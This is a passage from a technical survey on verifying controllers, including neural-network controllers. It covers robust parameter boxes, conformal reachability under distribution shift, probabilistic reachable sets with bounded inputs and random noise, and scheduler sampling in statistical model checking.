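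Willems's definition takes the box of parameter values as given. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) criticize this assumption in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*. They prove that, for a broad class of linear systems, any controller that works throughout a bounded box fails for some parameter values outside it. A controller designed to work for every case inside the box may do badly outside it, and its total risk can exceed that of a controller that fails in a few cases inside.

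Their example is a system with two uncertain parameters, p and q, both normally distributed. Controller A stabilizes every system in the box, while Controller B fails in one corner.

| | Smaller box | Larger box |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parameters lie in the box | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the box where B is unstable | 0.02% | 0.44% |
| Probability that A is unstable | 2.3% | 0.62% |
| Probability that B is unstable | 0.02% | 0.00003% |

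In the smaller box, p goes up to 7. Controller A becomes unstable when p reaches 10, whatever q is, and this happens in 2.3% of cases. Controller B is stable whenever p is less than 2q, so it tolerates a large p if q is also large. Its overall risk is 112 times lower than A's. With the larger box and different controller settings, the factor is 22,000.

The calculation is correct, but it does not support uniform sampling. Uniform draws from either box would also have ranked A above B, since A never fails there. In the larger box, they would have overstated B's risk by a factor of about 15,000, because the corner where B fails is extremely unlikely under the normal distributions. Knowledge of how the parameters behave beyond the box favours B, and a worst-case designer with that knowledge would have chosen a larger box.

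Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs less knowledge. They plot the share of stable systems against the size of the box, well past the expected bound. For the second pair of controllers, A stabilizes every system in the box up to a radius of 49.6, and B only up to 46.4. At a radius of 100, A stabilizes about 56% of the box and B about 75%. A designer who sees both the guaranteed radius and the share beyond it can weigh B's slightly smaller guaranteed region against its slower decline outside that region.

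### Learned controllers

The warning about the edge of the box applies fully to learned controllers. The crashes of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor in the fan's airflow illustrate this. Testing beyond the assumed bounds is useful whether the analysis within them is sound or relies on sampling.

The theorem of Barmish and Lagoa applies to reachability only in special cases. For a reachable-set estimate, the good set consists of the initial states and disturbance sequences whose runs stay in the estimate. If the closed loop is linear and the estimate is an ellipsoid centred on the nominal run, the good set is convex and symmetric, and a coverage claim under uniform sampling extends to the whole class of distributions. With a ReLU network, the argument still holds if the physics is linear and no run leaves the network's linear region around the nominal run. If runs enter other regions, the good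 set can lose its convexity or split into separate pieces. In ACAS Xu, where the advisory changes abruptly at a boundary, safe encounters lie on both sides of a thin set of collisions, so the good set is neither convex nor star-shaped. ACAS Xu also has no nominal encounter from which larger deviations become less likely, because the intruder may come from any direction.

The truncation principle holds for any network because it needs no condition on the good set. An analyst could rerun a uniform test on smaller boxes around the nominal values and report the worst failure rate. This takes little computation for two or three parameters and would have revealed the thin strip. For long disturbance sequences, the search has too many dimensions, and the independence assumption is often wrong. The stricter test from the 2002 survey could use a sound neural network verifier in place of Kharitonov's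 theorem, but if that verifier can handle the full box, it proves the worst-case claim directly, without sampling.

Recent work on sampled reachability rarely needs the uniform distribution to be least favourable. Dietrich and colleagues take the uniform distribution as part of the quadrotor problem, and Bak and Tran used it to match the range of their proof. Liu and colleagues come closest to a justification, since their bound requires the fewest runs when sampling is uniform. This is a reason to search the initial set evenly, as in the second criterion of Bai and colleagues, but not to expect that initial states in operation will be spread evenly.

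## A guarantee calibrated under one distribution and used under another

A real system's runs rarely follow the distribution used in simulation. Gusts may be stronger or last longer, and sensors may be noisier. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) shows how far to enlarge an estimated set so that its coverage claim still holds when the distribution changes by up to a chosen amount.

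They drew initial states uniformly from a box, added Gaussian noise, and recorded whole runs of a simulator. They used these runs to train a surrogate, a neural network that predicts an entire run from its initial state. A sound verification tool then enclosed everything the surrogate can predict for initial states in the box. The estimated set is this enclosure plus a margin for the surrogate's errors.

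Conformal prediction sets the margin. For each of m fresh runs, the analyst scales the surrogate's errors to comparable sizes and takes the largest over all steps and state variables as the run's score. With m = 10,000 and a target of 95%, the margin is the 9,501st smallest score. A new run from the same simulator is equally likely to rank anywhere among these runs, so its score lies within the margin with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over calibration batches, but with 10,000 runs the coverage typically varies by only about 0.2 percentage points between batches.

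### A margin for a family of distributions

Hashemi and colleagues assume that real runs follow some distribution in an ambiguity set around the simulator's. The set contains every distribution whose f-divergence from the simulator's is at most a radius τ. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions are by averaging a function f of the ratio of their densities, and the analyst chooses both f and τ. For each level of coverage in simulation, a one-dimensional optimisation gives the lowest coverage under any distribution in the set. The analyst uses this to find the simulation coverage that guarantees the coverage needed in reality, and takes the correspondingly higher score as the margin. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the real distribution, a radius of 0.1 can lower 99% coverage to about 92%.

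Total variation gives the simplest rule. Let P be the distribution used for calibration, Q the distribution in use, and A the event that a run stays in the estimated set. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference |P(E) − Q(E)| for any event E. Since A is one of these events,

Q(A) ≥ P(A) − TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − ε − TV(P, Q).

Coverage therefore falls by at most the total variation distance. The confidence 1 − β does not change, because the calibration runs still come from P. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the bound for both average coverage and coverage with a stated confidence. In general, no better bound is possible, because if even one possible run leaves the set, shifting probability τ to it from runs that stay inside lowers coverage by exactly τ.

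To keep 77% coverage after a shift of up to 0.225, the analyst must aim for 99.5% in simulation, apart from a tiny correction for the finite number of runs. If the shift can be as large as the permitted violation probability, such as 0.05 for a 95% claim, the required level reaches 100% and no finite margin is enough.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a quadcopter with 12 state variables and an unstable oscillator with two. A neural network controller held the quadcopter's height for five seconds. They increased the noise after calibration and compared margins with and without the allowance for a shift.

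| | Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | Oscillator, noise variance × 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed shift τ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Measured shift | 0.145 | 0.240 | 0.209 |
| Target coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Scores within the margin, with allowance | 88.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Scores within the margin, without | 70.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| Runs inside the set, with allowance | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |
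| Runs inside the set, without | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |

Without the allowance, the share of scores within the margin fell below the target in all three tests. The quadcopter's sets still contained all 10,000 test runs, because the sound analysis of the surrogate had made them much wider than necessary. Only the oscillator's estimated set missed its target.

The measured shifts are distances between distributions of scores, not of runs. A 50-step oscillator run contains 100 noise values. Raising their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1378 moves the distribution of runs by a total variation distance of about 0.98, which would leave no useful guarantee. The method can instead use the distance between the score distributions, 0.209, because the margin depends only on the score, and computing a score from a run can never increase the distance.

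However, the analyst has to know this smaller distance. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that τ is usually unknown in advance, though it can be estimated from data. In their experiments, they fixed τ first, then chose a shift to fit it and checked the fit with 300,000 runs. Anyone with that many runs of the real system could calibrate on them directly and would not need an allowance.

### Disturbances ten percent larger than assumed

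Suppose an analyst calibrates with disturbances drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], but the real ones are uniform on [−1.1, 1.1]. In a single step, the real disturbance falls outside the assumed interval with probability 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions. Twenty independent disturbances all stay inside with probability (1/1.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.149, so the distance between the distributions of whole sequences is about 0.85. Subtracting this distance from the calibrated 99% coverage leaves a guarantee of only about 14% under the real disturbances.

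Some systems do lose this much. If a controller fails whenever any disturbance exceeds 1, all of its runs are safe in calibration but only 14.9% are safe in use. The twenty-step sum loses much less. Its 99% interval under the assumed distribution is ±6.6, and about 98% of the real runs still fall within that interval. The total variation bound is the same for both systems because it does not account for how a disturbance affects the run.

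The bound is also very sensitive to small errors when there are many independent steps. If the real disturbances reach 1.0005 instead of 1, the distance over twenty steps is 0.01, so the permitted violation probability rises from 1% to 2%. If one disturbance is drawn and held for the whole run, the distance in the original example stays at 0.09.

A sound worst-case analysis for [−1, 1] also proves only that the sum stays in [−20, 20] when every disturbance lies in [−1, 1]. In 85% of the real runs, at least one disturbance falls outside [−1, 1], so the guarantee doesn't apply to those runs, even though hardly any of them would leave [−20, 20].

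Either analyst can prepare for larger disturbances by using [−1.1, 1.1]. The sound result is then [−22, 22], which also covers every smaller disturbance. The coverage claim, however, may not hold when the disturbances are smaller. If the real disturbances are uniform on [−1, 1], their joint density is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times the calibration density throughout the smaller cube, so a violation probability of 1% in calibration could be as high as 6.7% in use.

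### Allowing every distribution

The analyst could avoid choosing a radius by letting the ambiguity set contain every distribution over the initial states and disturbance sequences. If some run violates the requirement, one of these distributions gives that run probability 1, and the greatest violation probability is 1. If no run violates it, every distribution gives a violation probability of 0. In symbols,

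sup over all μ of Pr_μ(violation) = 1 if a violating run exists, and 0 otherwise.

A claim that the violation probability is below 1% for every distribution is thus equivalent to the worst-case claim, and so is a claim of below 50%. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives the general result that the highest expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the highest loss at any point of the set.

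Requiring the steps to be independent does not change this, because a fixed disturbance sequence is also independent, with each step taking its own value with probability 1. The family needs another condition to exclude such concentrated distributions. In robust control, the class behind the least favourable densities excludes them by requiring each density to decrease with distance from the nominal value.

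### Why some balls never reach the worst disturbance

Whether increasing the radius of an ambiguity set leads gradually from a coverage claim to a worst-case claim depends on how the analyst measures distance between distributions. The table compares three alternative distributions with a baseline of twenty independent disturbances, each uniform on [−1, 1]. Its last column gives the Wasserstein distance W∞, which is the farthest any single disturbance has to move when the analyst turns the baseline into the alternative while keeping that largest move as small as possible.

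| Distribution in use | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1.1, 1.1] at each step | 0.85 | infinite | 0.1 |
| Uniform on [0.9, 1] at each step | almost 1 | 60 | 1.9 |
| +1 at every step | 1 | infinite | 2 |

A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any single sequence, so its total variation distance from a distribution concentrated on the worst sequence is 1, the maximum. A ball around the continuous distribution that is large enough to include the concentrated one therefore includes every distribution. Distributions in a ball of smaller radius τ can give the worst sequence a probability of at most τ, and the guarantee over that ball is 1 − ε − τ. At τ = 0.5, the 99% guarantee for the twenty-step sum falls to 49%, with the interval still at ±6.6.

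The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the distribution in use gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero in calibration. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, a Kullback–Leibler ball of any finite radius around the calibration distribution therefore excludes every such distribution. Excluded distributions include one concentrated on a single worst sequence and the uniform distribution on [−1.1, 1.1]. The ball also excludes disturbances that keep their range but repeat one uniform draw for the whole run. Their total variation distance from the calibration distribution is 1.

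A Kullback–Leibler ball can contain distributions concentrated close to the worst sequence, but only if its radius is very large. Concentrating all runs on an event that has probability p in calibration requires a radius of ln(1/p). For the event that the sum ends at 18 or above, p is 1/20! and the required radius is 42.3. For the 1% of runs outside the 99% interval, it is only ln 100, or 4.6. At that radius the ball contains a distribution under which every run leaves the interval, so the coverage claim guarantees nothing, even though the ball is still far too small to include distributions near the worst case.

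Wasserstein distances depend on how far probability has to move, so two distributions can be close even if one puts probability on points where the other has none. In the sum, moving each disturbance by at most r changes the final state by at most 20r, so the analyst can keep 99% coverage by widening the interval from ±6.6 to ±(6.6 + 20r). At r = 0.1 the interval is ±8.6, which is valid for disturbances that are uniform on [−1.1, 1.1]. An exact calculation for that distribution gives ±7.3. The Wasserstein interval is somewhat wider than necessary, but it keeps the 99% guarantee, while total variation guarantees only 14% for ±6.6.

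At r = 0.67, the interval reaches ±20, the entire reachable set for disturbances within [−1, 1]. The claim is then as strong as the worst-case claim, and still informative because the interval has grown while the coverage has stayed the same. At r = 2, the ball contains every distribution on the disturbance set, including every fixed sequence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes more generally that the problem over a Wasserstein ball reduces to the classical worst-case problem once the ball's radius is at least the width of the set.

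This approach requires a bound on how strongly a disturbance can affect the run, such as the factor of 20 for the sum. For a learned controller, that factor is a Lipschitz constant, which the analyst may not know. ACAS Xu has no such constant because its advisories change abruptly.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of change. Every score may move by up to r, and a share τ of the probability may then move anywhere. If F(q) is the share of scores up to q in calibration, the lowest coverage for a margin q is

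F(q − r) − τ.

Setting r = 0 gives the total variation bound, and setting τ = 0 gives the W∞ bound. To restore the original coverage, the analyst raises the level of the calibration score by τ and adds r to the result. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this rule for safe planning. The rule suits a drone that usually flies in slightly stronger wind than the simulator's but occasionally meets entirely different conditions. The analyst must justify both r and τ.

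### Changing the initial states or the controller

An analyst can also choose a score that the shift hardly affects, instead of allowing for a larger shift. Huang and colleagues do this for changes in the initial states and the controller. They fit a linear model to recorded runs and calibrate only the difference between each run and the model's prediction from the same initial state and control inputs. If the model is exact, this difference contains only the effect of the noise. The method covers the initial states and inputs by propagating their whole sets through the model.

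Huang and colleagues calibrated on a linear system with five state variables, drawing initial states and inputs uniformly. They then changed both distributions and compared their sets with two alternatives that calibrate the position of the states directly, one with the fitted model and one without it. All three methods aimed for 95% coverage.

| Test runs | Calibrated prediction error | States calibrated with the model | States calibrated without a model |
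|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Initial states only at the corners of the box | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Inputs from a feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| A corner with a constant extreme input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The low figures come from runs near the edges of the reachable set, where the calibration runs rarely went. The robust sets have about six times the volume of the others, which makes them about 1.4 times as wide in each of the five dimensions.

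When the model is imperfect, the score still depends on the initial states and the controller. Huang and colleagues prove that the claim holds for every permitted initial distribution and controller if the analyst enlarges the margin by twice a bound on the effect of the model error. They leave finding such a bound from data to future work, so the high coverage in the table is a test result for this system. The calibration runs must also be independent draws from one distribution, and the noise must follow the same distribution during use as during calibration. The controller may change, but stronger noise would invalidate the claim, as it did for the oscillator.

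Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, reuse one set of error bounds for many tasks. The robot and its tracking controller form a new closed loop for each new reference path. Nath and colleagues calibrate a learned model's errors over many paths from a planner. For each new path, they then only need to compute reachable sets with that model, which is fast, and widen them by the stored bounds. With 100 calibration runs per system, the widened sets contained at least 99.5% of test runs on five simulated systems, including a swimming robot with 28 state variables.

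The remaining assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration scores and the new score does not depend on their order. Nath and colleagues ensure this by drawing each new path from the same planner and each true initial state uniformly from a small box around the start of the path. The stored bounds therefore apply to a new path only if it is generated in the same way as the calibration paths. If an operator replaces the planner or picks only the paths that pass closest to obstacles, the new scores may be systematically larger and the guarantee no longer applies.

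*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a controller that plans through states unlike those in its data. The calibration scores may come from different distributions, but the guarantee can lose coverage of up to twice a weighted sum of their total variation distances from the score's distribution at the planned state, plus a term that grows with the width of the tube around the plan. The theorem still requires the calibration scores to be independent of the new score, and it assumes that the distribution of the model's errors changes only gradually with the state and control input.

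## Systems with bounded inputs and random noise together

A drone often faces both kinds of uncertainty in the same flight. Its height sensor makes small random errors, and enough bench measurements can establish their distribution. The wind and the pilot's commands stay within known limits, but their distributions are unknown.

If the noise is Gaussian, a purely worst-case analysis gives no finite bound, because the noise can be arbitrarily large. A purely random analysis needs a probability distribution for the pilot's inputs, but an unknown pilot or an opponent may behave differently from the pilots in past flight logs.

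Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, therefore keep the two apart, as Jafarpour and colleagues do for noise that acts continuously. In discrete steps, the system is

X(t+1) = f(X(t), u(t), t) + w(t),

where the input u(t) lies in a bounded set U and w(t) is random noise. A learned controller can be part of f, with the wind as u. A set R is a δ-probabilistic reachable set at time t if, for every initial state in X₀ and every input sequence with values in U,

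Pr_w( X(t) ∈ R ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the noise has a distribution, so an operator who knows the initial state can rely on this claim for that particular flight, unlike a coverage claim averaged over initial states. This claim has no confidence level 1 − β because the noise distribution is assumed, not estimated from samples. It applies to a single time. Over 200 steps with δ = 10⁻⁴, adding the risks shows that the chance of leaving the sets at least once is at most 2%.

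The twenty-step sum shows how much the treatment of uncertainty matters. Each step adds an input bounded between −1 and 1 and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

| Treatment | 99.9% interval for x(20) |
|---|---|
| Inputs uniform and independent, noise random | ±17 |
| Every input sequence, noise random | ±35 |
| Every input sequence, noise cut off and then worst-case | ±101 |

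The first interval is too narrow for an unknown pilot. If the input is +1 at every step, about 75% of runs end outside it. The last interval is valid but assumes that twenty noise values, each about four standard deviations from zero, all push the same way.

### Separating the inputs from the noise

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen find such sets by comparing each noisy run with an imaginary noise-free run that has the same initial state and inputs. The noise-free run stays in an ordinary reachable set, which any sound method can enclose. If the two runs are at most r apart with probability 1 − δ, extending the enclosure by r in every direction gives a δ-probabilistic reachable set.

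The difficult part is a good value for r. Suppose that, for any fixed input, one step of f has Lipschitz constant L. Suppose also that the noise has mean zero and, in every direction, tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In each step the old deviation grows by a factor of at most L, and fresh noise adds to it. Because the fresh noise has mean zero whatever the old deviation is, the squares add on average. With n state variables, the mean squared deviation after t steps is at most nΨ, where

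Ψ = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(t−1))).

Markov's inequality turns this into r = √(nΨ/δ), but that radius rises steeply as δ falls. For two state variables and δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 1,414√Ψ. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen obtain a much smaller radius by following an exponential function of the deviation, averaged over all directions in space. The average depends only on the length of the deviation, which is what L controls, and each new noise value multiplies its expectation by a bounded factor. The result is

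r = √( Ψ (ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/δ)) ),

with ε₁ ≈ 8.0 and ε₂ ≈ 2.3 for a setting they use in their experiments. In the same example this gives 6.9√Ψ.

Alternatively, one can choose a bound that holds for all the noise values at once with probability 1 − δ, and treat the noise as another bounded disturbance. The next table compares the two radii after 100 steps, in multiples of σ, for two state variables and δ = 0.001.

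| L | Radius from the separation | Radius with noise cut off, then worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 65 |
| 1 | 56 | 649 |
| 1.1 | 170,000 | 890,000 |

At L = 1, the first radius grows with √t and the second grows at least with t, as in the twenty-step sum, so the ratio between them keeps increasing. For any other L, the ratio between the sums of noise levels off at √((1 + L)/|1 − L|), which is large only when L is close to 1. At L = 1.1, neither radius is useful after 100 steps.

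Liu, Jafarpour and Chen show that the formula's dependence on n and δ cannot be improved without further assumptions, though its constants can. In their linear example with two states, the exact radius for Gaussian noise at δ = 0.001 is 3.7√Ψ, while the formula gives 5.6√Ψ.

They also apply the method to a small fixed-wing aircraft that follows a straight line for 20 seconds. Wind adds at most 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and Gaussian noise disturbs the position and heading. At δ = 10⁻⁴, the computed envelope contained all 2,000 simulated runs. An envelope that failed ten times as often as δ allows would still contain all 2,000 runs more than 10% of the time, so the claim depends on the proof. The proof's weak point is the constant L, which they estimated from simulations, separately for each step, to make the sets smaller.

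The proof also requires the noise to be independent from one step to the next. A constant sensor bias therefore belongs in u, where the analysis allows it to act in the same direction for the whole flight.

### What the input may observe

Suppose that random noise picks one of 100 cells, an input also picks a cell, and the system fails if the two match. An input fixed in advance fails with probability 0.01, whichever cell it is. An input chosen after the noise has revealed its cell can match it every time. In symbols,

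max over u of Pr_w(u = w) = 0.01, but Pr_w(some u equals w) = 1.

Partial knowledge of the noise gives probabilities in between. If the input is selected knowing only which group of ten cells contains the noise cell, it can match that cell with probability 0.1. A simulation that draws both cells uniformly and independently gives 0.01 in every case, so its results cannot show that timing matters.

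The definition of a δ-probabilistic reachable set fixes the whole input sequence before any noise occurs. This suits an input like wind, which does not depend on the height sensor's errors, but not a pilot who watches the drone and reacts to movements caused by the noise, or an opponent who waits to act until the drone has drifted towards a wall.

The separation method also covers inputs that react to past noise, although Liu, Jafarpour and Chen state their theorem only for fixed inputs. The noisy run and its noise-free partner receive the same inputs, even when those inputs depend on past noise, and the partner stays in the ordinary reachable set. The bound on the deviation requires only that each new noise value be independent of everything before it, and this remains true with reacting inputs. In a nonlinear system, an input chosen with advance knowledge of the next noise value could break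 the bound. In the twenty-step sum, even such an input could not break it, because the input does not affect the distance between the two runs. A smaller set found by another method and checked only for fixed inputs may not hold when a pilot reacts to the noise.

Giving the opponent too much information is also a mistake. Computer security models often leave open the order in which a protocol's participants act, and an imaginary scheduler chooses it. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, explain that a scheduler who sees the outcomes of secret random choices is too strong an adversary, even for obviously correct protocols. They extend the modelling language so that an analyst can specify which random choices stay hidden. A control engineer must likewise decide what the opponent can see, for example a drone's position but not its sensor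 readings.

### Probabilistic zonotopes and conformal error bounds

Recent methods divide the uncertainty in other ways. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems with unknown matrices. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains and checks neural policies for systems with entirely unknown dynamics. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) assumes known dynamics but unknown errors in the network that interprets the sensor data.

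| | Initial state | Noise | Unknown part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modares and colleagues | every one in a set | a bounded part and a Gaussian part | every model that fits the data, with high probability |
| Ma and colleagues | random draw | included in the prediction error | every prediction error within a conformal bound |
| Geng and colleagues | random draw | the network's perception error | every perception error within a conformal bound |

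A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A probabilistic zonotope also includes vectors with Gaussian multipliers. Before computing reachable sets, Modares and colleagues limit the Gaussian multipliers to a range they stay within with probability 1 − δ in each step. They then propagate everything as a bounded set, so random errors in different steps cannot cancel. This is the more conservative of the two treatments of noise described above. The result holds over k steps with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)δ.

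In their simulations, these sets are two to three times smaller than those of a worst-case method for the same noise. The worst-case method has to cut off the Gaussian part, and Modares and colleagues set its δ to 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻³. With two state variables, this moves the cut-off from 3.5 to 6.2 standard deviations, which alone would enlarge the area of a purely Gaussian disturbance set by a factor of 3.2. Most of the reduction in size therefore comes from accepting a larger chance of failure.

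For a system with two states, the area of the reachable set after four steps is 115.2 with probabilistic model and noise sets, 142.4 with worst-case versions of those sets, and 151.6 with an earlier worst-case method. If the matrices are known, the area is only 15.6, so learning the system better would reduce the set far more than any choice about the noise.

Modares and colleagues also show that treating the narrower, probabilistic cut-off as a hard bound undermines the worst-case claim. The noise exceeds the cut-off with probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per step, so the claim's premise fails in about 4% of runs of 100 steps and 31% of runs of 1,000 steps. In those runs the state may still stay in the set, but the claim no longer guarantees it. Their own guarantee also weakens over longer runs. With δ = 10⁻³, it is about 90% over 100 steps, and the formula falls below zero over 1,000 steps. Setting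 δ to 10⁻⁶ raises the guarantee over 1,000 steps to 99.9% and moves the cut-off only from 3.5 to 5.0 standard deviations.

Modares and colleagues also tested the method on a model car. On one run they had kept out of the calibration, the sets contained 96.4% of the states for a target of 90%, and 98.2% for targets of both 95% and 99%. They conclude that the car met the guarantee, but 98.2% is below the 99% target. That result would be consistent with one miss in about 55 states, which is too few states to test a 99% claim either way.

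Ma and colleagues start with a neural network that predicts the next state. They record runs of the real system under the learned policy, and conformal prediction gives a bound on the prediction errors over a whole run. From each of 2,000 further initial states, they check whether the predicted run stays safe for every error within the bound. If a share v of these initial states passes, their theorem bounds the probability of a safe run from below by

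(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here N is 2,000, α = 0.1 is the permitted chance that the errors exceed their bound, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky choice of initial states. Even if every initial state passes, the result is only 0.83.

The theorem assumes that the error bound holds with probability 90% from every fixed initial state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over initial states, so the errors could exceed the bound every time from a tenth of them. Subtracting α from the fraction of initial states that would pass, instead of multiplying that fraction by 1 − α, removes the problem. If at least 97% of initial states would pass and at most 10% of runs have errors above the bound, then at least 87% of runs are safe, wherever those errors occur. Multiplying would give 87.3%, so the difference is small when nearly all initial states pass. When half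 of them pass, subtracting lowers the result from 45% to 40%.

In a cart-pole balancing task, Ma and colleagues could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of the other methods did as well on simulated drones, but only because their policies had learned to keep the drones almost still.

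Geng and colleagues account for perception errors that depend on the state, such as a camera image blurring at high speed. They divide the state space into boxes and compute a separate conformal bound for each, with the permitted chances of failure adding up to α. A sound tool then computes reachable sets from the whole initial set, for every perception error within these bounds. Their theorem guarantees that a run stays in these sets with probability 1 − α over random initial states and noise together, not for each initial state separately. If the camera always fails from one rare starting position, the conformal bounds may not include those errors, and a run from that position can leave the computed sets every time.

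### Neural reachable tubes without disturbances

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats control as a game between the controller and the disturbance. It computes a value for every state, which is positive if the controller can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. The computation needs a grid over all the states, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network, which can also handle bounded disturbances and adversarial inputs. But the network makes errors, so the resulting safe set has to be checked.

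Lin and Bansal check the set that a network classifies as safe by running the learned controller from random initial states in it. In one test with three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs ended in a collision, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They then retrain the network on simulated results, giving the most weight to states it had misclassified as safe. For a rocket that has to land without entering forbidden zones, no part of the original safe set met their target of 99.99%. After retraining, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.19.

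The dynamics in these tests have the form ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the controller's action. The model has no disturbance, so Lin and Bansal neither sample one nor compute a worst-case rule for it. The claim therefore covers a share of initial states for cars and rockets that respond exactly as the equations predict. Both this paper and their earlier *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

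In the present tests, a single safe run shows that the controller can keep that initial state safe, but if a bounded wind were added, the run would show this only for the wind simulated. The analyst could use the learned values to estimate the worst-case wind for each state, and simulating against it would be a harder test than drawing the wind at random. But if the learned values are wrong, the estimated wind may not be the worst one, and the simulations may undercount failures. To claim that all but a share ε of initial states are safe in every allowed wind, the analyst would need a sound bound over all such winds for each sampled state.

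*From Global to Local*, by Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), has the same limit. In their simulated drone race, a learned policy flies the drone inside a region certified by sampling, and a slower planning method takes over elsewhere. To build the main region offline, they simulate pairs of runs from nearby initial states and use the largest distance between paired runs as a safety margin. During the race, they extend the region with a ball around the nearest point on its edge. They simulate runs from random points in the ball, and if any run fails, they shrink the ball and try again with new points. The equations contain no disturbance, so the certificate does not cover a gust of wind or an opponent that departs from the model.

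Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole shrink-and-test procedure to future work. If each test accepts a bad ball with probability at most β, a procedure with at most M tests accepts one with probability at most Mβ, so choosing a small enough β would be a simple way to provide this part of the guarantee.

Disturbances in sensor data are easier to include if the analysis does not rely on sampling. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) rewrites a controller with uncertain state estimates as an equivalent closed loop that existing Hamilton–Jacobi tools can analyze. Its examples are an aircraft on a taxiway and a rover with a neural controller.

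### Simulators that settle open choices at random

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event by running a model many times. Some models leave choices open, such as which of two waiting processes runs first. A simulator has to make these choices to continue, and how it makes them can determine the estimate.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives an example from SystemC, a language for modelling hardware and software together. The standard simulator always runs the process that joined the queue first, so in the example it tries only one of two possible orders and produces a probability of 0. The paper gives 0.5 as the ideal answer and changes the simulator to choose the next process uniformly at random.

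Trying both orders is an improvement, but the average of 0.5 is not the probability under either order. If the event never happens in one order, that average means it always happens in the other. The paper notes that the final scheduling policy is often unknown and that the verification should not depend on it. The range from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) describes results of this kind, which give the lowest and highest probabilities over a class of schedulers. The class matters because it determines what information a scheduler may use for each choice.

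Computing these extremes exactly can take too much computation for large models, so researchers have tried sampling schedulers instead. As *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) points out, a simulator that makes every open choice at random cannot estimate the probability under any particular scheduler. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses separate random number generators for the noise and for the open choices. The analyst keeps the second generator's seed fixed over many runs, while the noise varies, to estimate the failure probability for one scheduler. The analyst then repeats this with other seeds and looks for the highest value.

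With two independent generators, the second would make the same sequence of choices whatever the noise had been. To avoid this, *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) computes a new seed at every step from the scheduler's number and all the states so far. A sampled scheduler then always makes the same choice after the same history, but its choices can depend on the noise observed so far.

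This solves the problem of averaging over schedulers but not the problem of finding the worst one. In the game with 100 cells, a scheduler that sees the noise needs a reply to each cell. If it draws these replies at random, each has a 1% chance of matching, so a typical scheduler wins about 1% of games. The best of a million sampled schedulers would win 8% or 9%. Only one of the 10²⁰⁰ equally likely schedulers wins every game.
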